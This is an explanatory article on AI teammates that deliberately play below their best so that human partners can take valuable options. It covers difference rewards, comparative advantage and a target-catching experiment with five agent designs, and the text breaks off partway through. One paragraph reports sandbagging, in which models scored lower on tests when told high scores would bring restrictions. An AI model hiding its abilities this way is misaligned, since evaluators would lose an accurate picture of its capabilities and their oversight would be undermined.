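# AI partners that leave the most valuable options to people: when deliberately weaker play helps a team and when it backfires

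## What does it mean for an AI partner to play below its best on purpose?

Human–AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems working towards a shared goal. Some of these systems only give advice and leave every decision to the person. Others act for themselves, in the same game or workspace and at the same time as their human partner. An AI that acts for itself may well be faster than its partner, and its designers have to decide how much of the work it should do. One answer is to have it sometimes do less than it could.

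Suppose a person and an AI play a video game in which they catch moving targets and share one score. Two targets are in reach, one worth 10 points and the other 3. The AI is the faster player and could catch the 10-point target, but it goes for the 3-point one.

By taking the 3 and leaving the 10, the AI has passed up 7 points. Whether the pair gains or loses depends on the person. If the person catches the 10, the pair has 13 points, the same total as if the AI had taken the 10 and the person the 3. The AI's restraint can help if the person had already set off for the 10. If the AI had raced for it too, the person's trip would have been wasted, and the 3 might have drifted out of play in the meantime, leaving the pair with 10. If the person misses the 10 that the AI left, the pair ends up with 3.

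The team score is the total points that the human and the AI earn together, which both are meant to maximize. A partner's own score counts only the points that partner collects. Yielding means leaving the human an option that the AI could have taken. Complementarity means that a human and an AI do better together than either could alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) puts complementarity at the centre of its account of human–AI teams.

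Whether an AI is playing "below its best" depends on which score is meant. Going for the 3 is below its best if the aim is a high score of its own. It may still be the best move for the team, where the AI's marginal contribution (the team score with a given action minus the team score without it) matters rather than the number printed on the target.

### Four things an AI can give up

Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, built a game much like the one above and wrote five AI partners for it. Their baseline, the Ignorant agent, tries to score the most points and ignores what the human is pursuing. Several of the others hold back different things.

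An AI gives up value when it leaves the more valuable options to others, as the Bottom-Feeder agent does by chasing the least valuable targets available. It gives up priority when it avoids whatever the human has chosen. The Omit agent, for example, excludes from its plans the target the human has clicked on and any others the human will pick up on the way there. An AI gives up speed when it waits, as the Delay agent does by pausing between targets for about as long as the human has recently been taking to choose a new one. Finally, an AI gives up strength when its moves are themselves weaker, as when an adviser gives less accurate answers than a better model would.

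An AI partner that gives up some of its own strength can improve its team's results, though the evidence comes mostly from AI that advises. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes an adviser made of specialised parts, one for building trust and one for correcting errors. Each part alone is less accurate than a standard model optimised for its own accuracy, but the combination raised the accuracy of the human–AI team by up to 9% over the standard model. An older experiment, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018), used a task like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, in which an AI suggested a machine and the person decided which to play. A small drop in the AI's own performance could cause a disproportionately large drop in the team's, while a large drop could improve the team's result slightly. The relationship is so irregular that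 a designer cannot predict how a weaker adviser will affect a team without testing it with people.

One agent can give up several of these things at once. Mayer and colleagues built the Delay and Bottom-Feeder agents on top of the Omit agent, so both also give up priority. To isolate the effect of slowness or poor targets, one has to compare these agents with the Omit agent, because a comparison with the Ignorant agent also includes the effect of giving up priority.

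### Inability, easy opponents and concealment

An AI partner yields a target only if it could have taken it. If it can't reach a target worth 10 in time, it gives up nothing by taking one worth 3. In Mayer and colleagues' game, the agents meet this condition by design because all five run the same search algorithm, which checks every possible sequence of up to three interceptions. The agents differ in which targets they may consider, how they value them and how soon they set off. The human player sees only a coloured square heading for a low-value target.

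A parent who plays chess badly so that a child can win is also holding back, but as an opponent, and an AI can do the same. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) proposes systems that mix cooperation with competition and match the user's level, so that the challenge is neither too hard nor too easy and the user can experience beating the machine. In a contest, whatever the AI gives up goes to the other side, and the benefit is the trainee's practice or confidence. When partners share a score, the points for a target that the AI leaves and the human catches go into the same total, so one can check whether that total went up.

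An AI model may also do worse on a test than it could in order to hide its abilities. This is called sandbagging, and it worries researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Sandbagging stops working once the evaluator knows about it. Yielding probably works better when the person knows that the AI will leave the 10 alone, because they can plan around that.

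### Where the idea came from

The famous AI systems of the 2010s that played Go, StarCraft and Dota learned to maximize reward through self-play, which means playing against other AI agents, often past versions of themselves. This training produced programs that could beat human experts, and it was natural to hope it would also produce good teammates.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why an AI that expects perfect play is safe against an opponent but can do badly with a teammate. In a contest, the AI might pick the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. If the human then blunders, the AI gets 7, because an opponent's mistakes can only help it. If the two share a payoff instead, the AI picks the branch that leads to 8 points, provided that the human makes the right reply. When the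 human makes the wrong one, both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots, plate the soup and deliver it. One of their examples resembles the case of the two targets. A human cook stands near the plates and a finished soup, and the AI stands at a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the most efficient plan is for the human to add the onion and the AI to deliver the soup. But the human is evidently about to pick up a plate. An AI that expects perfect play still goes to get a plate, so both cooks try to deliver the same soup. The team would do better if the AI left the soup to the human, even though that plan would be less efficient if both played perfectly.

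In simulation, agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with a program that imitated human play. Agents trained with a model of a human did much better with that program. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly, and Carroll and colleagues attributed the gains to the agent adapting to the human. They suggested that earlier mixed teams of humans and AI in Dota and Capture the Flag may have done well because of the AI's individual skill, with little coordination involved.

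Strouse, McKee and colleagues identified the same problem in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), where they called self-play agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators". They instead trained an agent with a group of partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. Kantack (2021) explained the problem more simply in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, saying that a self-play program has practised working with a copy of itself, which is different from working with a person.

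Kantack's own program played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. One version learned to imitate 376 decisions Kantack had made in play, and a second then trained for high scores with the imitator as its partner. The second version came to discard cards more readily than the imitator did, probably, Kantack suggests, because it was better at choosing what to discard and could spare its partner the task. It averaged 20.1 points when paired with a copy of itself, slightly less than the 20.6 of a version trained for self-play. In an early test with only two people, it scored higher with a human partner than with its copy, and higher than the 17 that the two humans scored together. When 21 people who were new to the program played with it, the average was 16.5, which still won the competition Kantack had entered. The second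 version's slightly lower score with a copy of itself is a more solid finding than its advantage with human partners.

Self-play still has this weakness, but programs written by the newest AI models largely avoid it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report results for a harder version of *Overcooked*. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 172 with the partners they had trained with and 36 with agents from separate runs of the same training. Chirra and colleagues then told AI models to write game-playing programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. In the same kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with programs from independent runs. All of these partners were software, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.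 A high joint score also doesn't show how a person and a machine should divide the work, since two cooks can coordinate perfectly while one does nearly everything.

Mayer and colleagues built their five agents to try to turn people's preferences about AI partners into simple rules. Earlier studies had found that people like AI partners whose behaviour they can predict, and that they care about warmth as well as competence, which developers of learning algorithms rarely consider. One rule sends the AI after the lowest-value targets. Mayer and colleagues write that this "appears irrational at face value" but may serve collaboration, because the AI's actions then complement the human's. This was their reason for building the agent, not yet a result. The rule looks irrational when judged by the AI's own score. If the task is to maximise the team score, it makes no difference which partner earns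 a point, and chasing the 3 is a mistake only when it lowers that score.

### Three measures of a good partner

If the AI catches both targets in the opening example, the team scores 13 points and the person scores none. If the AI catches the 3-point target and the person catches the 10-point one, the team still scores 13, but the person has scored 10 of them. The person may think the AI was generous, or that it wasn't smart enough to notice the 10-point target. The team's result, the person's own result and the person's opinion of the AI are therefore separate measures, and a change to the AI can improve one and harm another.

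Complementarity is a demanding standard for the team's result, and Gonzalez and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed and dependent on context. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, recounts an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which human–AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one case the human alone was right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, so the AI helped the person a lot but would have done better by itself. These results are a reason for caution about having a strong AI defer to a weaker partner. They apply less directly to games like the one with the targets, where partners can chase different targets at once instead of having to agree on a single answer.

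An AI's objective can be the human's own result, which usually gets less attention. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) defines "altruistic regret" as the payoff the partner would have had under a benchmark solution minus the payoff the partner actually got, summed over the rounds. The AI's own payoff is not counted. The benchmark is the worst solution for the partner among those that count as efficient in the theory, so the AI has to secure the partner a minimum payoff but need not hand over everything. In practical cooperation, an outcome with little regret for the partner is expected to have little for the AI too, which is plausible when the two share a goal and less so when their interests diverge.

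Most research still values collaboration mainly for what it adds to headline performance, according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), but some recent experiments also ask players for their opinions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played *Overcooked* with various agents, and the experimenters counted collisions per delivery and had the players rate how fluent the coordination felt. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent. Players rated the agent that earned the highest team scores as more adaptable, less frustrating and less of a hindrance than the others.

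Such agreement is unsurprising when one agent coordinates better than the rest, but there is less reason to expect it when an agent yields. Mayer and colleagues recorded the human's points, the AI's points and the total separately. They also had each player rate the agents on eight questions, then asked which of two agents the player would rather have as a partner.

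## When does taking a less valuable option raise the team's score?

In the opening example, suppose the person is heading for the 10-point target and would catch it without the AI. If the AI gets there first and the person arrives too late to catch anything else, the AI's marginal contribution is 10 − 10 = 0. If the AI takes the 3-point target instead, its marginal contribution is 13 − 10 = 3, although its own score drops from 10 to 3.

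### Rewarding agents for what they add

Researchers who train groups of software agents have used this subtraction as a training signal since the late 1990s, usually calling it a "difference reward". If every agent receives the team's score as its reward, the reward doesn't show whether any one agent's action affected that score. An agent that receives only its own score may learn to collect points that a teammate would have collected anyway.

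Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, define an agent's reward as the team's result minus the team's result with that agent's actions deleted:

difference reward = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except this agent's)

They call it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived. The agent can't influence the second term, so any action that raises its reward raises the team's score by the same amount. Giving every agent the full team score has this property too, but in a large team the effects of everyone else's actions obscure the effect of one agent's choice. Subtracting the second term removes much of that noise.

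In one of their examples, two routers each have a packet to send. A shared link costs x³ in total when x packets use it, and each router also has a private route that costs 2. A router acting alone would choose the shared link, at a cost of 1. If both choose it, the total cost is 8, and if both use their private routes, it is 4. The total is lowest, at 3, when one router uses the shared link and the other uses its private route. If one router is already using the link, a second would add 7 to the total by joining it but only 2 by using its private route, so a router with a difference reward yields the link. In simulations of larger networks, costs per packet were up to 32% higher when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic than when routers learned from a difference reward.

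*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) directly compared the possible rewards by training teams of eight simulated hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft to fight a spreading fire. The simulator could replay a step without one agent's work, keeping the random events the same, to calculate exactly how much difference that work made in that step. The burn score, a measure of how long the map burned, was 26.6% when all agents shared one reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. Teams trained with difference rewards also did better in all eight paired runs than teams trained with a "local" reward, which counted the burning or nearby cells that each agent treated. The local reward resembles a player's own score in the target game because two agents that soak the same cell both get credit for it, whereas the difference reward gives nothing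 to an agent that merely repeats a teammate's work.

The same idea works less reliably for teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which one model writes out its reasoning on a maths problem and the other gives the answer. They credited the first model only with the pair's improvement over the second model working alone. On one set of problems, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward for the four models in their main comparison. On other sets the results were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%.

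### A rule for choosing a target

During a game, an AI has to estimate in advance how much it would add to the team's score by taking a target. Let v be the target's value and p the chance that the human gets it if the AI leaves it alone. Suppose the AI always catches the target it goes for. The team then gets v from a target the AI takes and an average of pv from one it leaves, so taking a target adds v − pv, or (1 − p)v. The AI should take the target for which this amount is largest.

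The table applies this to three targets worth 10, 6 and 2 points, for three human players of different ability.

| Human's chance of getting the 10, the 6 and the 2 | What the AI adds by taking the 10 | By taking the 6 | By taking the 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | the 2 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | the 6 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | the 10 |

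The first player will probably catch the 10 and the 6 but has almost no chance of reaching the 2, so the AI adds the most points by collecting the 2. The second player is nearly as likely to get the 10 but has only an even chance of getting the 6. The third player misses the 10 half the time, so the team would score less if the AI left it for that player.

Engineers use a similar calculation to divide work among robots. In Mendoza, Su and colleagues' *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026), delivery drones face uncertain travel times, and each one picks the delivery that adds most to the expected number completed. In simulations with up to 100 drones, this method completed a competitive share of deliveries with less computation than the alternatives. A delivery fails only if every drone assigned to it fails, so a drone that is certain to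 succeed adds 1 − p when its only partner on that delivery has a chance p of success. All deliveries count equally in that study, but *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) includes the value of each target in a closely related problem. If the AI has a chance q of success and the target is worth v, the AI adds q(1 − p)v.

A team can still get stuck when all its members follow this principle. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) reports that in problems of this kind, a team can settle on a plan that no agent would change on its own, even though it achieves only half of the best possible result. For example, suppose there are two targets worth 10 and 9, and the human can reach only the 10 while the AI can reach either. If the AI heads for the 10, the human has nothing left to do, and the pair gets 10 points instead of 19. Neither can raise the score by changing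 plans alone.

An AI falls into this trap if it estimates p from what the human is doing now. Because the human is standing still, p looks like zero and the 10 looks like the better target. But p is the chance that the human would get the 10 *if the AI left it*, which here is close to 1. With p that high, taking the 10 adds almost nothing to the team's score, so the AI goes for the 9.

### What changes when the human can switch

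The rule treats each target separately, so it assumes the human's chance of getting the 6 stays the same when the AI takes the 10. But a real player whose target disappears will look for another one. The argument below is based on the arithmetic of such games, not on experimental findings.

Suppose switching is free and each partner has time for one target. If the targets are worth 10 and 3, the pair scores 13 whichever partner takes the 10, so leaving it to the person gains nothing. If the targets are worth 10, 6 and 2, the partners score 16 by taking the top two, whoever takes which. If the AI takes the 2 and leaves the 10 to the person, the total drops to 12.

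The difference reward doesn't capture this effect because it removes one agent's action while holding everyone else's fixed. Wolpert and Tumer regard that as a strength, since nobody has to work out what would have happened without the agent. With a human partner, though, whether yielding was worthwhile depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Yielding pays only if there is some friction, meaning something that stops the human from moving smoothly to the next-best target. Let h be the chance that the human catches the 10 if the AI leaves it, and s the chance that the human still gets the 3 after the AI has taken the 10. The expected team scores are then:

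- AI takes the 10: 10 + 3s
- AI takes the 3: 3 + 10h

Yielding is better when 10(1 − h) is less than 3(1 − s). The left side is what the team loses on average because the human sometimes misses the 10. The right side is what it saves on average by not making the human switch. If switching always works, the right side is zero, so yielding can't be better. If switching works half the time, yielding is better only when the human has more than an 85% chance of catching the 10, and if switching never works, that threshold drops to 70%. Yielding therefore helps most when the human reliably catches what they are chasing but is slow to switch.

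The targets' values also matter. If the targets are worth 10 and 9, and the human manages to switch to the 9 half the time when the AI takes the 10, then leaving the 10 raises the team's expected score only if the human has more than a 55% chance of catching it. The AI risks little by leaving the better of two similar targets, but much more by leaving a 10 to collect a 1.

Friction can arise when both players chase the same target and one of them travels for nothing. The human may also notice too late that a target has gone, or be unable to reach any of the others. In Mayer and colleagues' game, a player can switch targets at any moment without penalty, but can't recover the time already spent travelling, and targets leave the screen if nobody catches them. Chasing the same target is more of a problem with at most 5 targets on screen than with 15, when the two players rarely want the same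 one. Yielding might also change how hard the human tries, which could increase these gains or eliminate them.

Catching a 1-point target adds only 1 point to the team's score, because it doesn't make room for a better target sooner, as it might in other games. The game keeps tracking a caught target's path invisibly and releases a new target only when the caught one would have reached the edge.

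### When the AI is better at everything

An AI that outperforms its human partner at every job can still raise the team's score by leaving the human the more valuable one. Suppose two jobs each need one worker, and each partner has time for only one job. The AI would score 12 on the first job and 10 on the second, while the human would score 9 and 2. The team scores 14 if the AI takes the first job and 19 if it leaves that job to the human.

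If the AI takes the first job, the team gets 12 + 2 = 14. If it takes the second, the team gets 10 + 9 = 19. The AI's own score falls by 2 but the team's rises by 5, because the human scores only 3 points less than the AI at the first job and 8 less at the second. Economists call this comparative advantage. The human has a comparative advantage in the first job because taking it means giving up only 2 points on the second, while the AI would give up 10.

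The benefit shrinks as the AI improves. In the next table the human's scores stay the same while the AI's grow in proportion.

| AI's scores on the two jobs | Team score if the AI takes the first job | Team score if it leaves that job to the human | Effect of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 14 | 19 | +5 |
| 24 and 20 | 26 | 29 | +3 |
| 36 and 30 | 38 | 39 | +1 |
| 48 and 40 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
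| 96 and 80 | 98 | 89 | −9 |

The human always does 7 points better on the first job than on the second. The number of points the AI gives up by leaving the first job to the human grows from 2 to 16. Once that number exceeds 7, the AI's choice lowers the team's score, even though the human still has a comparative advantage in the first job.

The example also depends on the AI's time being scarce. An AI that could finish both jobs at its original level would score 22 alone, more than either way of dividing them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that in a model where each party can take on unlimited work, each task should go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, after allowing for risk, so comparative advantage has no role. In the target game, the AI can only be in one place at a time, so the human's help is useful as long as there are worthwhile targets the AI can't get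 to.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired the chess program Maia, which imitates human players, with Leela, which learned through self-play. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as half, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and a similarly strong version of Leela averaged 0.35 against the same opponent. With a manager trained on game results, the team averaged 0.54. With an idealised manager that could simulate the outcome of each choice, it averaged about 0.80.

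Shoresh and Loewenstein then tested stronger versions of Leela against correspondingly stronger opponents. The gains shrank, and in the two most lopsided teams neither the learned manager nor a chess expert program could beat Leela playing alone. The idealised manager still could, by using Maia sparingly. So the weaker partner could still help, but the practical managers couldn't tell when to use its moves. Chess is also a harsher test than the target game, because a team plays one move at a time and using the weaker partner's move means discarding the stronger one's.

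Some language models already choose sensibly between acting and giving way in a simple setting. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a person each had a character in a maze. Only one character could move per turn, and the model decided which. When the human's route to the goal was two steps shorter, three capable models gave the human the first move about 80% of the time, always with a suggested direction. When the routes were equal or the AI's was shorter, they almost always moved their own character. They did this without being told the distances. Command R, a weaker model, involved the human with little regard for who was closer. In this study, "comparative advantage" means having the shorter route, which is a simpler idea than the one in economics. The four human players were all authors of the paper.

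### The best option the human won't get

Mayer and colleagues' agents don't calculate p, but each acts as if p had particular values. The Ignorant agent acts as if p is zero for every target, meaning the human will never catch anything, so the most valuable targets are always worth taking. The Omit agent acts as if p is 1 for the targets it leaves out and zero for all the others. The Bottom-Feeder agent acts as if the human will get everything except the least valuable targets. These descriptions are approximate because all the agents plan up to three catches ahead.

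The Bottom-Feeder's guess is reasonable when there are few targets and the human is quick. If five targets are on screen and the human will catch the best four, the AI should take the fifth. But suppose the five are worth 12, 9, 7, 4 and 1, and the human has time for only the best two. The AI should then take the 7, and if it takes the 1 instead, the team scores 6 fewer points. With fifteen targets, there will usually be several good ones that the human can't reach. Mayer and colleagues remark that low-value targets are best ignored when targets are plentiful. Values in their game run from 0 to 15, with low values more common, so the Bottom-Feeder often has a nearly worthless target to chase.

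"Always take the lowest-value option" is thus a crude approximation of "take the best option the human will not get". It is attractive because the AI only has to know that people tend to go for valuable targets, not how skilled the human is or what they will do next.

The Omit agent comes closer to the better rule, but it can still make two kinds of mistake. If the human clicks on a target that is too far away to catch, the agent leaves it alone even though the human will miss it. The agent may also take the target that the human planned to catch next, because it has information only about the current click and the path towards it.

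Looking at one target at a time can also mislead an AI. A target worth 3 that lies on the way to one worth 8 may be a better choice than a target worth 5 on its own. Similarly, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on automation, shows that when a job consists of a series of steps, the cheapest arrangement can give the AI a step at which the human has the comparative advantage, because of who does the steps before and after it.

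### What the AI has to predict

To estimate p, an AI must predict where the human is heading and whether they will arrive in time. To account for switching, it must also predict what the human would do if the target disappeared.

This is hard to learn from past team scores. Moghaddasi examined four programs trained to predict the firefighting team's results. Their predictions were good, but their estimates of how much individual actions contributed were 9 to 42 times larger than the contributions measured by replaying those actions. One agent's choice usually makes a small difference compared with the randomness of the fire, so a program can predict the team's total accurately while badly misjudging the effect of a single choice. An AI partner trained only to predict the team score could similarly misjudge how much leaving a target would lower that score.

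The alternative is to model the partner directly. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Too many cooks* (2020), agents in a kitchen based on *Overcooked* infer who is doing which part of a recipe by watching each other move. With two cooks and two jobs, there are four possible allocations, because the cooks can split the jobs in two ways or both work on either one. The program, called Bayesian Delegation, gives each allocation a probability, which starts higher if the cooks can finish the jobs in it quickly. After every move, it raises the probability of the allocations that would make that move likely and lowers the others. It then plans its next move as if the most probable allocation were correct.

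The same method would work for a human running towards one of two targets. Suppose the AI starts by assuming the human is equally likely to want the 10 or the 3. The human has an 80% chance of stepping left if they want the 10 and a 30% chance if they want the 3. After one step left, the probability that they want the 10 is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. After a second, it is 88%. By then the AI can leave the 10 to the human with some confidence, although it still doesn't know whether they will get there in time.

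Pairs of agents using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for pairs of "greedy" agents, which chose whatever they could finish fastest and ignored their partners. The greedy pairs also made about 17 moves per game that undid the previous one, compared with 1 for Bayesian Delegation. A version that started with the same beliefs but never updated them took 37.6 steps, so most of the improvement over the greedy agents seems to have come from considering the division of labour at all. Updating mattered most in awkward situations, such as when each agent held an ingredient that the other needed. Agents that didn't update could get stuck because neither would put theirs down, but with Bayesian Delegation one agent gave way.

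Bayesian Delegation also helped when the partner was greedy. The mixed pair took 58.9 steps, fewer than two greedy agents but far more than two Bayesian Delegation agents.

Wang and colleagues asked 45 people to watch short scenes and judge what each cook was doing, but no human played with the agents. Bayesian Delegation's estimates matched people's judgements better than those of the four alternative programs. That is encouraging for a system that has to infer human intentions, though it may be easier to match the judgements of people who are watching than of people who are playing.

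A person's movements don't always reveal what they know. *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Hand and Brain chess, in which one partner names a piece and the other decides where to move it. Naming the piece that a grandmaster would move can be disastrous if the partner doesn't see the right square. In the paper's own task, an AI and a simulated user searched for the highest point of an unknown surface, with the AI choosing one coordinate and the user the other. An AI that estimated what the user believed, how slowly they changed their mind and how much they liked to explore did better than one that acted only on its own beliefs, as long as the user didn't explore too much. In the target game, a 10 that the human hasn't noticed has a low p even if it is right beside them, so the team may never get it if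 the AI leaves it there.

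## What happened to scores when an AI took the least valuable targets?

Mayer and colleagues tested the Bottom-Feeder agent in an online experiment that they first posted in February 2025 and published a year later with a smaller follow-up. For the first experiment, they recruited 300 US residents and analysed the 287 who gave complete answers. Each person played with two of the five agents. The goal was the highest possible team score, but everyone received $5 regardless of the score.

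### The game

The game takes place in a circle seen from above. The human moves one coloured square and the AI moves another. Targets appear at random points on the edge, cross the circle in a straight line at a constant speed and disappear when they reach the edge again, unless someone catches them first. All of them are slower than the squares, some by only 1% and some by half.

Players click on a target and the game steers their square along the best path to meet it, so success depends on which target a player chooses and how quickly. If the target is too far away to catch, the square moves to the edge of the circle and waits there until the player clicks on something else. A square also collects anything it runs into on the way, so an agent that is after low-value targets can pick up a valuable one by accident.

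The amount of orange in a target shows its value. Over half of the targets are worth less than 5 of the possible 15 points, and only about one in nine is worth more than 10. Cross-hairs in the two partners' colours mark the targets they are chasing, so the human can always see where the AI is going. The human, AI and team scores appear next to the circle.

Each person played four three-minute rounds, two with at most 5 targets on screen and two with at most 15. At each density, they played one round with each of their two agents. Mayer and colleagues varied the order of the agents and densities between players so that practice would not favour any one agent.

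Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning with AI Assistance* that scores in an earlier, single-player version of the game kept rising until about the third four-minute round. Players in the experiment with the five agents played for only twelve minutes in total, the length of three such rounds, so many of them were probably still learning when it ended.

The agents introduced themselves by colour, as "Green-Bot" for example, and each came back under a different colour in the second half, so players had reason to think they were meeting four different bots. This kept their first impressions from influencing their later judgements, but it left them only three minutes to discover what a partner would leave for them. The experiment therefore tests only what happens when players aren't told that their partner will leave them the valuable targets.

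### How the planner chooses

All five agents use the planner from the single-player game, where it suggested moves to the player. For each sequence of up to three catches, it calculates where its own square and all the targets would be after each catch. It then adds up the points and picks the sequence with the highest total.

Later catches count for less because a new target may appear and make another plan better. Mayer and colleagues explain in their appendix that the planner multiplies the value of a future catch by 0.9 for every new target expected to appear before the AI can start on that catch. Suppose the AI can catch a 6 at once, then a 10 after two new targets should have appeared, and then a 5 after two more. The plan is worth 6 + (10 × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.9⁴), or about 17.4 points.

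The planner repeats this calculation continually during the game. It switches plans only when a new one is at least 20% better, because otherwise it would keep changing direction as new targets arrived. In the example, it would drop the plan worth 17.4 only for one worth at least 20.9. People in pilot studies found the AI erratic when the threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher.

This makes the AI easier to play with, but Karny and colleagues found that the 20% rule lowered the planner's score by about 10% when it played alone. It was still good enough to beat most people. The rule also applies to the Ignorant agent, so the study's selfish baseline already plays somewhat below its best for the human's benefit, and the experiment has no agent that tries to score as many points as it can.

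### What each agent changes

The Ignorant agent uses the planner unchanged. The Omit agent updates the list of targets it leaves to the human whenever the human clicks on a new one. If the human abandons a target worth 9 for one worth 12, the Omit agent must leave the 12 alone but can go for the 9.

The Divide agent does the same, but considers only targets that it can catch in the half of the circle opposite the human's square. The dividing line runs through the centre, at right angles to the direction of the human's square, so if the human is at the left edge, the AI has the right half. The halves swap when the human crosses the centre, so a target that the AI was about to catch can suddenly be off limits.

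The Delay agent bases its pauses on the human's last five response times, meaning the gaps between finishing one action and starting the next. It moves as fast as the Omit agent but loses its advantage in thinking time.

Mayer and colleagues describe the change for the Bottom-Feeder agent as "inverting the target values", but their description doesn't include a formula. Subtracting each value from 15 would work, because the planner would then count a target worth 0 as 15 and a target worth 15 as 0. Simply putting a minus sign in front of each value would make every catch lower the planner's total, so the best plan would be to catch nothing.

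This formula would still reward the agent for catching as many targets as possible. Three targets worth 5 each would count as 30 before discounting, twice as much as a single worthless target. The agent would also chase worthless targets unless another rule excluded them. If the game divides its range of values into sixteen equal bins, one for each score from 0 to 15, about one target in eight is worth nothing. Catching one of these keeps the AI out of the human's way but adds nothing to the team score.

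### Who scored the most

Mayer and colleagues measured each score as a share of the points available in the round, so that a lucky run of valuable targets would not distort the comparison. The table shows which agents did best.

| | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest AI score | Ignorant | Ignorant |
| Lowest human score | With Ignorant | With Ignorant |
| Highest human score | With Delay, then Divide | With Bottom-Feeder |
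| Team score | Ignorant best, Omit close behind | Omit slightly ahead of Ignorant, but not reliably |

Of the five agents, the Ignorant one most often took targets that its human partner was already chasing. When there were at most 5 targets, people scored more with each of the other four agents than with the Ignorant one. The Bayes factor for this difference was above 100, meaning the data are over 100 times more likely if the difference is real than if there is none. When there were at most 15 targets, people's scores differed less between agents.

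The Bottom-Feeder agent was designed to let people concentrate on the most valuable targets, and people scored highest with it when there were 15 targets. But with 5 targets, they scored higher with a partner that was slower or stayed on its own side. When targets are scarce, the human's score seems to depend more on how many targets the AI takes, and where, than on which ones it takes first.

The team scores are less favourable to yielding. With 5 targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored the most on average, even though its human partners scored the least. Each of the four yielding agents must therefore have lost more points than its human partner gained. Suppose the human gets 30% of the available points and the Ignorant agent gets 45%, for a total of 75%. If a yielding agent raises the human's share to 36%, the team does better only if the agent still gets more than 39%.

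That result conflicts with part of the reasoning behind the experiment. Mayer and colleagues expected teamwork to matter most when targets are scarce. The Ignorant agent did get in people's way, but its teams still came out ahead. One possible reason is that people adapted by yielding to the agent. They could see its cross-hairs, so they could give up a target that it was sure to reach first and choose another.

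With 15 targets, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly higher than the Ignorant agent's, with a Bayes factor between 0.4 and 1. A value below 1 favours no difference, but by the usual convention it must fall below one third to count as even moderate evidence. The experiment therefore shows neither that the Omit agent raised the team score nor that the two agents were equally good. Mayer and colleagues conclude that teams with the Omit agent did as well as teams with the Ignorant one "and sometimes better", but their evidence is too weak to establish "sometimes better". It does show that people scored more with the Omit agent and that any loss in team score was small.

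Mayer and colleagues plot the Bottom-Feeder agent's team scores but don't discuss them in the text. Their ranking at density 5 still shows that its teams scored less on average than those of the Ignorant and Omit agents, although players at that density chose it as a partner more often than any other agent. The text doesn't rank it at density 15. But when Mayer and colleagues suggest agents for designers who care mainly about the team score, they name only Ignorant and Omit, and they call the Bottom-Feeder's strategy "disadvantageous" when targets are plentiful. So the Bottom-Feeder, which helped the human's own score most at density 15, probably wasn't the best agent for the team's score.

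These comparisons are also less precise than you might expect from the number of participants. If Mayer and colleagues assigned the agents evenly, about 115 people played with each one, and only about 29 people played with both agents in any given pair. Most of the evidence about how two agents differ therefore comes from comparing different people. The effect on the human's own score is large enough to detect despite this, but a difference of a percentage point or two in the team score could easily go undetected.

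### Why the number of targets matters

We can use the distribution of values to estimate how much the AI gives up by taking the worst target. The estimates in this part come from the rules of the game, not from recorded rounds.

In the distribution that Mayer and colleagues used, the chance that a target is worth more than a fraction x of the maximum is (1 − x)². Ten points is two thirds of the maximum, so a target has a (1/3)², or one in nine, chance of being worth more than 10. If there are 5 targets and their values are independent, the chance that none is worth more than 10 is (8/9)⁵, or 55%, the chance that exactly one is worth more is 35%, and the chance that two or more are is 10%.

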